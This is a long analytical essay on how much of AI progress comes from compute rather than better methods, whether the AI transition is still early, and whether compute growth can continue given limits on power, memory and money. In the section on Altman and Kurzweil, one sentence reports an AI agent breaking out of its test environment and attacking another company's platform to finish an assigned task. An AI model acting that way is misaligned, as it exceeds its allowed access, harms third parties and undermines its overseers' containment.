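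This makes algorithmic progress partly an effect of compute. Once researchers had the transformer, the measured efficiency of language models relative to LSTMs would have kept rising even if nobody had invented anything else, because companies trained larger transformers. The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency grows about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

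The simple formula for effective compute misses this because it multiplies two quantities as if they were independent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme alternative:

capability = min(methods, compute) × compute

If methods and compute are both at 1,000, capability is a million. Improving methods to 5,000 changes nothing until compute grows too, so progress eventually stops if compute stops growing.

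That paper presents the case against the simple formula as conclusive, which seems too strong. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers four or five orders of magnitude. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling laws hard to reproduce, and unreliable when built from small models. Gundlach and colleagues report that if the gap between the two powers were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the small-scale measurements held fixed. They also note that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better.

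Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, though, cites two other studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant factor of two. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the coefficient on compute rose over their three periods, as it should if newer methods pay off more at scale. It rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the increase was too small for their data to distinguish from chance.

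### Progress without the extra compute

These results give a rough estimate of how much AI would have advanced if compute had never grown. A millionfold increase in physical compute, ending at the 2023 frontier, and the 3,360-fold gain from methods together amount to about 9.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Without growth in compute, the best models would still use about 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at that scale, better methods reduce the compute needed by only about a factor of 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. Holding compute fixed would therefore have removed about 86 percent of the advance, compared with 37 percent, or 3.5 orders of magnitude, for holding methods fixed.

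The two figures add up to more than 100 percent because part of the advance needed both the transformer and the compute that makes it so much better than an LSTM. That part disappears if either is removed, so it can be credited to human ingenuity as reasonably as to hardware. But if the extrapolation is roughly right, researchers could not have achieved most of this progress on the computers of 2014.

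Forethought makes a similar comparison using the first version of the figures. The efficiency of methods doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at that fixed level would have come from the transformer.

The experiments that lead to better methods also require compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Reinforcement learning would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, and became important only with much larger models. A laboratory with little compute may therefore reject its best idea because it looks mediocre in every test the laboratory can run. None of the studies counts the compute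 used in experiments, so they probably understate how much progress would have been lost without it.

Better data is the main reason to doubt that compute matters quite this much. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what people call better algorithms is better training text. Companies once used raw web pages, but now they filter them heavily and add training text written by models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models with different combinations of designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent.

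A company could have made such improvements without training larger models. However, the experiment used fairly easy tests and models that were tiny by industry standards. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also argue that many new designs were valuable because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small-scale experiment cannot measure. Nobody has published the same comparison at frontier scale.

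### Small models that overtake large ones

Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere before co-founding Adaption Labs, thinks that scaling is becoming a less effective way to improve AI. She questioned whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) and developed her answer in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Her main evidence is that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. She attributes much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as training a model on examples of instructions, letting it look up documents, or having it reason step by step. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict pretraining loss but not performance on tasks.

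Her comparisons damage the compute theory less than they first appear to, because parameter count is a poor measure of compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 8B has 4 percent of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute. It used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, which was trained on only about 370 billion tokens. A fivefold reduction in compute is impressive, but it is about what one would expect from the shared improvements that Mertens and colleagues measured.

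Many small models also depend on larger ones. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 percent on MMLU-Pro. The compute required fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. (It fell about 8,000-fold if one includes small developers.) But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left. Training the original had taken nearly 300 times as much compute as the researchers counted for Minitron. Anyone who already has the larger model does save compute this way, and a company can make many small models from one large one. But this doesn't show that the first model to reach a new level could have been small.

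Hooker's argument is stronger on what more compute will achieve in the future. She told Fortune (2026) that "most labs won't quadruple the size of their model each year" because the standard design is saturating. She has a commercial interest in this view, since Adaption Labs is a bet against ever larger models, as Albanie and Wang have in theirs. The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's pretraining losses fell faster in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with saturation unless better methods produced most of the fall. Her observation that useful abilities don't follow the loss curve closely has held up better, as the arrival of reasoning models showed.

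### Which firms and countries lead

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to compute. Secret methods can be very valuable, but leading companies have increased their compute by much larger factors than any lasting efficiency advantage the study found at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues give another reason to expect large companies to lead. If new methods save more compute at larger scale, the companies with the most compute also gain the most from each published idea.

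The lead this creates may be short. Suppose a company has a tenth of the leader's compute but equally good methods, and both increase their compute about fourfold a year. The company will match the leader's present compute in about 20 months. If their shared methods also improve threefold a year, it will match the leader's present performance in about 11 months. The leader will have improved by then too, so the company will remain about 11 months behind.

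DeepSeek's quick progress toward matching OpenAI's o1 is consistent with this. Epoch AI finds it unsurprising that a company with less compute could come close within months if efficiency improves several-fold a year, particularly if it could also learn from a stronger model's answers. This is evidence that a country with fewer chips can follow closely, but weaker evidence that it could lead, because a follower already knows that the goal is achievable and roughly which methods work.

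Compute gives much less of an advantage in uses that don't require the best model. The compute needed for a fixed score falls steeply, so abilities that only a few companies had at first soon become affordable to small firms, poorer countries and individuals. Mertens and colleagues note that criminals benefit too. A government that controls access to large amounts of compute could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but to prevent that spread it would have to keep lowering the amount of compute at which controls apply.

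## What it means to say that we are early

Even if compute explains most past progress, Albanie and Wang need further premises to conclude that most of the change lies ahead, and neither of them lists these in one place. The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems have become more capable mainly because they have used more compute.
2. Compute will still grow by a large factor.
3. More compute will keep producing more capable systems.
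4. Effects on work and daily life lag behind what the systems can do.
5. So most of the AI transition, the change to an economy in which machines do much of the thinking, lies ahead.

Albanie supplies the first three by appealing to Moravec and to the hardware due in the next few years. Wang adds the fourth in *2025 Letter*. He separates what models will be able to do from how they will affect schools, jobs, elections and copyright, and finds the social effects much harder to predict. He compares AI in 2025 with the first weeks of COVID. AI had already changed homework, software engineering and research mathematics, and he expected molecular biology and product design to follow.

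The conclusion can hold even if one of the three forecasts (premises 2, 3 and 4) is wrong. Most of AI's effects are still to come if models are going to improve enormously or if society responds slowly, and either condition is enough without the other. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each forecast, and treats them as independent, should be only 51 percent sure that all three are true, but about 93 percent sure that at least one of these two conditions holds.

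However, the slow-response route leads to a much less exciting conclusion. If models stopped improving tomorrow, companies would spend some years fitting the existing ones into their work, and then the transition would be over. Most of it would still lie ahead, but the whole transition might not be very large, since "early" describes only the fraction that remains.

### Four measures that can disagree

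The fraction also depends on what one counts. There are at least four candidates:

- Compute used: how much of all the compute that the transition will ever use has gone by already.
- Orders of magnitude: how many of the eventual factors of ten in compute growth have gone by.
- Abilities reached: how many of the relevant human skills machines have matched.
- Economic effect: how much of the eventual change in work and output has happened.

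Suppose that compute has grown 4.5-fold a year for 15 years and will do so for six more, after which nobody uses any compute at all. Suppose also that AI can already do 60% of the kinds of office task, actually does 2% of the hours of office work, and will eventually do all of it. These figures are invented, but they could all be true on the same day.

| Measure | Share already complete |
|---|---|
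| Compute used | about 0.01% |
| Orders of magnitude | about 71% (9.8 of 13.7) |
| Abilities reached | 60% |
| Economic effect | 2% |

If we measure the transition by total compute used, almost any point in it counts as early. At this growth rate, the halfway point comes only about five and a half months before growth stops, assuming people also stop using compute then. If they kept using it at the final rate, the halfway point would come even later.

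It makes more sense to count in orders of magnitude, since equal gains in performance have tended to require equal multiples of compute, as in chess. But the answer depends on the starting point, because more of the growth is already behind us if we count from the laboratories of the 1970s than if we count from 15 years ago.

If we measure how early we are by what AI can do, the answer depends on which abilities we list. A list of exams like MMLU would have put models near the end of the transition by 2024, but a list that included running a company would not. The answer also depends on whether the list stops at what humans can do, because nobody knows how much more is possible.

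On economic effect, the case for being early is easiest to make. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, an interview of February 2026, that the company's revenue was then running at about $10 billion a year. Patel put the world's wages at around $50 trillion, or 5,000 times as much. (Revenue understates the effect, because customers usually get more value from a product than they pay for it.)

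### Wang's record of feeling late

Part of Wang's case is autobiographical. According to *2025 Letter*, he felt late to AI at a high school science fair in 2015, because the image-recognition network AlexNet already existed. He felt late again as an undergraduate in 2017, after AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go player, then when GPT-3 came out in 2020, and when he joined DeepMind. Each time, new results within months convinced him that he had been early. He infers that he is probably early now, too.

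Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for this kind of reasoning. After n successes in n independent trials, it gives the chance of another success as (n + 1)/(n + 2). For four successes in four trials, that is 5/6, or about 83 percent.

But Wang's four occasions are closer to one long observation than to four independent ones, because the progress after 2022 that proved him wrong about 2022 also proved him wrong about 2015, 2017 and 2020. They are evidence against anyone who thought in 2015 or 2020 that the field was about to stall. They are weaker evidence about 2026, because anyone watching a field that had kept progressing would have a similar record, even if progress were about to stop.

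People who feel late to a field can be wrong for decades before they are right, as happened in aviation. An engineer who felt late to fast aircraft in 1930, 1945 or 1960 would have been wrong. In 1976, an SR-71 flew at about 2,193 miles per hour, and no crewed jet has officially gone faster since. An engineer who joined the field that year and felt late would have been right, but would have had the same reasons for feeling late as the earlier engineers who were wrong.

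The arithmetic of steady growth explains where the feeling comes from. Wang cites growth in training compute of four to five times a year. Take 4.5, and call the compute used in the latest year C. The year before used C/4.5, the year before that C/4.5², and so on, so the total ever used is

C × (1 + 1/4.5 + 1/4.5² + …) = C × 4.5/3.5 ≈ 1.29C.

The latest year's share is therefore 3.5/4.5, or about 78 percent, and it was the same in 2015 and 2020 as in 2025. Newcomers always find that more than three quarters of all compute to date was used in the year before they arrived, so they naturally think they are too late. If growth continues for another year, that year will use 3.5 times as much compute as all earlier years combined, and the same people will naturally think they were early.

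Both impressions depend only on the growth rate. The 78 percent would be the same in the first decade of a century of growth as in the final year before a collapse, so neither the feeling of being late nor the memory of having been wrong about being late is evidence of how much growth remains.

### The trends behind the trend

Wang also argues that the growth of AI rests on older and longer trends. *2025 Letter* describes three layers. The top layer is the time horizon, which has doubled about every seven months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The middle layer is 15 years of rapid growth in training compute, and the bottom layer is 50 years of Moore's law. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He plotted the speed of computers over five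 generations of technology, and expected it to keep doubling for another century as engineers moved to new technologies.

Wang takes his idea of firms as information processors from Herbert Simon, who won both the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics. Like a computer, a firm has limited capacity to process information, and it uses a hierarchy to divide the work. Firms also have learning curves: their cost per unit falls predictably as the total number of units they have made grows. On this view, people were building better information processors long before computer chips existed.

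The long trends make a sudden halt less likely. If one technology reaches its limit, the incentives that produced it will push people to find another. For instance, processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, and chipmakers turned to doing more calculations in parallel, which happened to suit neural networks very well. The Diff, a newsletter on business and technology, describes technological progress as "a stack of S-curves", in which each method matures and another takes over.

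But the longer trends are also much slower. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, is growth of about 1.4-fold a year. Compute for AI grew 4.5-fold a year because companies also spent more money and designed chips specifically for AI. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes a little under five years, compared with about 20 at the pace of Moore's law. So even if the 50-year trend continues, the next decade may not resemble the last one.

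How quickly costs fall along a learning curve also depends on how quickly production grows. Suppose the cost of computing falls by 20 percent each time total production to date doubles. If production grows 4.5-fold each year, the total doubles every five and a half months and costs fall by about 38 percent a year. If yearly production then levelled off, each doubling would still cut costs by 20 percent, but the next would take about 15 months, the one after that two and a half years, and the one after that more than five.

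The choice of trends also introduces some selection bias. Wang's list runs from corporations to chips to AI because each kept growing long enough to lead to the next. Aircraft speed would have looked like a good candidate in 1960, but it later levelled off.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, responds to the usual objection to arguments from trends, that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids." (A sigmoid is an S-curve, which begins like an exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling.) The essay agrees that nothing grows forever, but argues that this is little help unless one knows when the flattening will start.

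The mathematics shows why this is so hard to see in advance. The standard S-curve is

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r sets the early growth rate, and m is the date at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula is almost exactly K × e^(r(t − m)), a pure exponential. The gap between the two always equals the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. At 5 percent of the ceiling, the S-curve is 5 percent below the exponential.

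With early growth of 4.5-fold a year, the approach to the ceiling looks like this:

| Date | Share of ceiling | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years before the midpoint | 1.1% | 4.5-fold |
| 2 years before | 4.7% | 4.3-fold |
| 1 year before | 18% | 3.9-fold |
| Midpoint | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 1 year after | 82% | 1.6-fold |

A year before the midpoint, annual growth has slowed only from 4.5-fold to 3.9-fold, and outside estimates of a company's compute can easily be off by more than that difference. We also can't determine the height of the ceiling from early data, because doubling the ceiling K and moving the midpoint m five and a half months later leaves the early part of the curve practically unchanged.

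Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran into this problem when they fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and argued that the trend was about to level off. On the day their preprint appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Albanie's figures also suggest that the trend was not leveling off. The length of task that the best model could complete half the time rose from about five minutes in early 2024 to 4 hours 49 minutes by late 2025. It doubled more than once every four months on average, faster than the long-run trend, although he warns that the margins of error are wide.

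The same ambiguity should worry optimists. An exponential would fit the data well whether growth had no ceiling in sight or was two years from the midpoint of an S-curve. A flattening score on a single exam is no clearer, since the exam may just have become too easy.

### Gott's rule and its critics

If the shape of the curve doesn't show when it will bend, one might try to estimate this from its age. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, published a rule for doing this in *Nature* in 1993. If we observe a trend at a random moment in its life, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so there is a 50 percent chance that it lies between a quarter and three quarters. This means there is a 50 percent chance that the trend will continue for between a third and three times as long as it has already lasted.

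A 15-year trend in compute therefore has a 50 percent chance of lasting between 5 and 45 more years. The chance that a trend will continue for more than Y times as long as it has already lasted is 1/(1 + Y). For a 15-year trend, that gives an even chance of at least 15 more years, a 25 percent chance of less than 5, and about a 6 percent chance of less than one. The 95 percent confidence range is about five months to 585 years.

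Gott came up with the rule at the Berlin Wall, as the physicist Carlton Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). The Wall was eight years old, so Gott told a friend that it had a 50 percent chance of standing for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

Caves objects that Gott's rule ignores everything one might know about a thing except how long it has lasted. For example, the rule gives a 90-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 180. Data on how long humans live would give a better estimate.

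In a follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he also rejects the derivation. Before you know how old something is, it may be reasonable to assume that you are equally likely to be seeing it at any point in its life. Once you learn that it is 15 years old, your estimate of how long it will last depends on how common you think lifespans of 16, 30 or 300 years are. Gott's numbers follow if you assign equal probability to ranges that span the same multiple, so that a lifespan between 10 and 100 years is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. That assumption might be suitable if you know nothing about the thing, but seeing something at a random moment doesn't by itself justify it.

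Applying this argument to AI raises two more difficulties. People ask how long a trend will last once it has become spectacular, so they aren't asking at a random moment. They also choose when the trend started. If it started 15 years ago, the estimate is 5 to 45 more years. Starting with the arrival of reasoning models about two years ago gives eight months to six years, and counting 50 years of Moore's law gives 17 to 150 years. The upper ends are absurd as forecasts of compute, because growth of 4.5-fold a year for 45 years would multiply it by about 10²⁹.

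Astral Codex Ten defends a looser version called Lindy's law, by which we should expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Random Chaos, a blog, summarises the essay as treating this as a default for cases in which nobody understands what produces the trend. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads, or the thermodynamic limits of an engine, can make a better forecast. The essay supports the default with examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would end, among them the official bodies that kept predicting an end to falling birth rates and kept underestimating solar power. But Spain's economy had grown for well over a decade before 2008, and anyone who extended that trend in 2009 would have been badly wrong about the next ten years.

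By this standard, Lindy's law is a poor guide to premise 2, because people know a good deal about what makes compute grow, including the price of chips, the supply of electricity and how much money companies can raise, all of which they can study directly. The law suits premise 3 better, because nobody has a good theory of how much ability the next tenfold increase in compute will bring. In both cases it sets a reasonable burden of proof, which is that someone who says a 15-year trend will end this year should have a specific reason.

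### "The takeoff has started" and "the end of the exponential"

The heads of two leading AI companies have described the same period in nearly opposite words. Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Eight months later, Amodei told Patel he was amazed how few people recognised that "we are near the end of the exponential".

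Amodei judges how early we are by the ability of the models. He says they have gone from the level of a bright high school student to that of a university student, and then towards PhD-level and professional work. The endpoint is what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He gave this a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and had a hunch, at about 50/50, that it would take only one to three years.

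He does not think the effects are nearly over, because he expects a second exponential, the spread of the models through the economy, to lag behind the first, though it will be faster than for any earlier technology. Large companies still need legal review, security checks and managers who can explain the purchase. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the country of geniuses by a year or two, or possibly five. Anthropic's spending plans reflect that uncertainty. If the company committed to a trillion dollars of compute a year and its revenue was only $800 billion, he says, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

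Amodei still believes a version of the compute theory that he set out in 2017, in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that clever techniques matter little compared with raw compute, plenty of varied data, long training and a few other ingredients. But he expects the growth of compute to slow. He estimated that the industry's compute, measured in gigawatts of power, was growing about threefold a year and might reach 300 gigawatts in 2029. Even an economy growing by 10 to 20 percent a year can't support that growth for long.

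Altman thinks much of the hard scientific work, which he calls the "least-likely part", is done, and he expects the insights behind GPT-4 and o3 to take AI very far. He thinks the use of AI to speed up research, including research on AI, has only begun, and so has the social change that will follow. He warns against looking for a dramatic moment, because an exponential "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

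By July 2026, Altman was saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Kurzweil had used the word for an unmistakable break. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and expected humans to merge with computers around 2045. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity had not arrived, because AI systems did not yet set their own goals or sustain themselves. Days earlier, an agent running on OpenAI's models had broken out of its test environment and attacked another company's platform, but it did so to complete a task people had given it, and OpenAI could still shut it down. Altman and Jackson may agree about what happened and disagree only about what to call it.

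Altman and Amodei also differ mostly because they measure different things. Both expect AI to match or exceed the best human minds within a few years and most of its effects to come afterwards. They think the transition is late if measured by AI's abilities relative to humans, but early if measured by its economic effects.

Altman and Amodei seem to differ on whether anyone will notice the change. Altman expects it to feel "impressive but manageable", with wonders that soon become routine. Amodei insists that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. They may also differ on how much capability lies above the human level. Altman leaves that open in his essay, but Amodei talks of an end, which suggests that he is thinking mainly of progress up to that level.

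Amodei and Wang disagree more plainly about dates. *2025 Letter* gives Wang's estimate for AGI as 8 to 15 years away, although Dahl reports only that Wang now expects it in his lifetime. If the 8-to-15-year estimate is reported correctly, Wang thinks AI is at an early stage in its abilities as well as its economic effect. Amodei's hunch implies a country of geniuses by early 2029, several years before Wang's range begins.

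## Whether computing power can keep growing

Continued growth in compute is the easiest premise to check in the argument that AI is still early, because companies and governments publish figures on chip sales, electricity and investment. Published growth rates for AI compute range from about 2.5-fold to 5-fold a year, mostly because analysts measure different quantities.

### Training runs, installed chips and new sales

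The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fastest. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 percent range of fourfold to sixfold. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Installed capacity is how many operations per second all the world's AI chips could perform together. Analysts measure it in H100 equivalents, named after a 2022 Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million, three times the total a year earlier, though perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that installed capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

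A change in the pace of growth shows up first in sales of new chips. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI estimate that the capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI earlier published a rate of 3.3-fold a year, which it described as growth in "total available computing capacity" but fitted to quarterly sales from 2022 onwards. That rate is higher because it includes the surge of 2023.

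Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are too weak to distinguish from chance. They may only reflect a gap between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

| Quantity | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | about 5-fold a year | since 2020 |
| Capacity of all chips sold to date | 2.6-fold | year to mid-2026 |
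| Capacity sold each quarter | about 2.5-fold a year | since 2024 |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold | year to mid-2026 |

A slowdown in sales takes time to show up in installed capacity. If sales grow 2.5-fold every year, the latest year's sales make up 60 percent of all the capacity ever sold. If sales then stayed flat, the total would still rise by 60 percent the next year and 38 percent the year after.

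Li's figure for agents is much higher than the others because arithmetic is only part of what a chip does. A model writes its output one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory for each token, so faster memory can help more than faster arithmetic. Newer chips have much faster memory. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold rate of improvement to slow. That rate applies to running models, so it doesn't mean that anyone can train a model with 4.6 times as much compute.

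### Spending, better chips and longer runs

The cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49), close to the actual fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth came from spending more and a quarter from better chips. If spending on the largest run stopped rising, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years instead of less than a year and a half.

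Some of the extra money paid for longer runs rather than for more chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training, and thinks that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A simple model shows why. Suppose a company needs a model by a fixed date, starts training L years before that date, and can't upgrade its equipment during the run. If the effective compute that it can afford grows at a continuous rate g, the useful work it gets done is proportional to

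L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. For growth of 3.8-fold a year, g is about 1.33 and the best length is nine months. By starting earlier, the company would gain time but would spend all of it on worse equipment and older methods.

On current trends, the largest training runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90 percent range of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in computing power would slow to about 2.9-fold (5^(2/3)), unless companies add chips faster to compensate.

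The leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, a company whose compute grows fourfold increases its share by about half each year. At that rate, two companies that start with a combined 20 percent would have 80 percent in a little over three years, and after that they could grow no faster than chip production.

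Better chips are the source of growth most likely to last into the 2030s. Longer training runs and larger shares are one-off gains that will probably run out before 2030. How long spending can keep rising depends on how much of the world's electricity, factory capacity and money AI already uses.

### Electricity and local opposition

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that they would use 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, and attributed about three quarters of the increase to AI (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). The IEA lists delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the main obstacles. In Texas, Northern Virginia,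 Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the local grids can now support, and the IEA expects that some will never go ahead.

AI's share of the increase is about 390 TWh, or 44 gigawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's present use at tens of gigawatts. If AI used 20 gigawatts in 2025, it would have about 3.2 times as much power in 2030. Each gigawatt will also provide more compute. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold between 2023 and 2025 while its power grew 9.5-fold, so compute per gigawatt rose by about 34 percent a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 4.3.

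Together, these changes would give AI about 14 times as much computing capacity in 2030 as in 2025, or 1.7-fold growth a year. (Starting from 10 gigawatts gives 1.9-fold growth, and starting from 30 gives 1.6-fold.) The IEA's projection implies much slower growth than the 2.5-fold rate of recent chip sales.

It also conflicts with Amodei's estimate that the industry might reach 300 gigawatts in 2029. Running all year, 300 gigawatts would use about 2,600 TWh, more than twice what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. The IEA is one of the official bodies that kept underestimating solar power, and companies can avoid the queue for a grid connection by installing their own gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis. But manufacturers of turbines and transformers have long waiting lists too, so the actual figure is probably between the two estimates.

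Announced projects are a poor guide to what companies will build. Uptime Institute (2026) cites Wood Mackenzie's finding that developers added 49 gigawatts of projects to the American pipeline in the third quarter of 2025 and 25 gigawatts in the fourth. Yet the property firm CBRE found that capacity under construction in North America's main markets fell slightly over the year, from 6.4 to 6 gigawatts. CBRE's count leaves out large remote sites, but they can hardly account for a gap of that size.

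Local opposition has become a further obstacle. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. A developer who loses such a vote can often build in another county, so such votes mainly delay construction.

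State governments could do more to slow this growth. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that 13 states will host 70 percent of the American data centre capacity planned for 2028. Ten of those states elected governors on the same day, and nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new data centres. If several of these states paused them at once, companies would struggle to find other sites with enough power by 2028.

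### Packaging and memory

Advanced packaging is the step that joins an AI chip's logic die, which does the arithmetic, to the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. Venkat Somala found, in an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, that packaging and memory held back production more than logic dies did in 2025. Packaging also limits how powerful a single chip can become. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) describes a report that Nvidia dropped a design with four dies in one package because of concerns about manufacturing it.

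Manufacturers can expand chip packaging within a few years. Factory capacity is a harder limit, because AI has grown partly by taking over factories that used to serve other customers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the chip industry before ChatGPT as having an overhang of capacity that companies could quickly redirect to AI. The essay cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use most of the world's output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. AI's demand for memory has already made laptops and phones more expensive.

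AI already uses 69 percent of memory, so taking over the rest would increase its supply by at most 45 percent. Any further growth would have to come from new factories, which take years to build, or from designs that need less memory. There may be more room in logic chips. AI chips bring in about a third of revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips (Morgan 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). AI could therefore triple its share at most, and AI companies would have to outbid every maker of phones and computers to do so.

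None of this had stopped supply from growing by late 2026. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter to the third. It shipped about 65 percent more chips, and they were more powerful on average. But this doesn't establish a trend, because it covers one quarter at one supplier that was moving to a new chip model.

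### Money

Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output. The table shows how much investment two rates of growth in chip sales would require, assuming that investment reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and that chip performance per dollar keeps rising 49 percent a year.

| Year | Sales of compute grow 4-fold a year | Sales of compute grow 2.5-fold a year |
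|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | $4.7 trillion |

Fourfold annual growth would cost around a seventh of world output by 2030, which is implausible unless AI has already made the economy grow much faster. Growth at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year would cost perhaps 3 or 4 percent of world output. That is conceivable, but three more years at that rate would require spending over $20 trillion a year.

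Companies will have to raise more of this money from outside. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that by the third quarter of that year, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, so changes in investor confidence would affect construction more directly.

Investors did grow more worried that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent in a day. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

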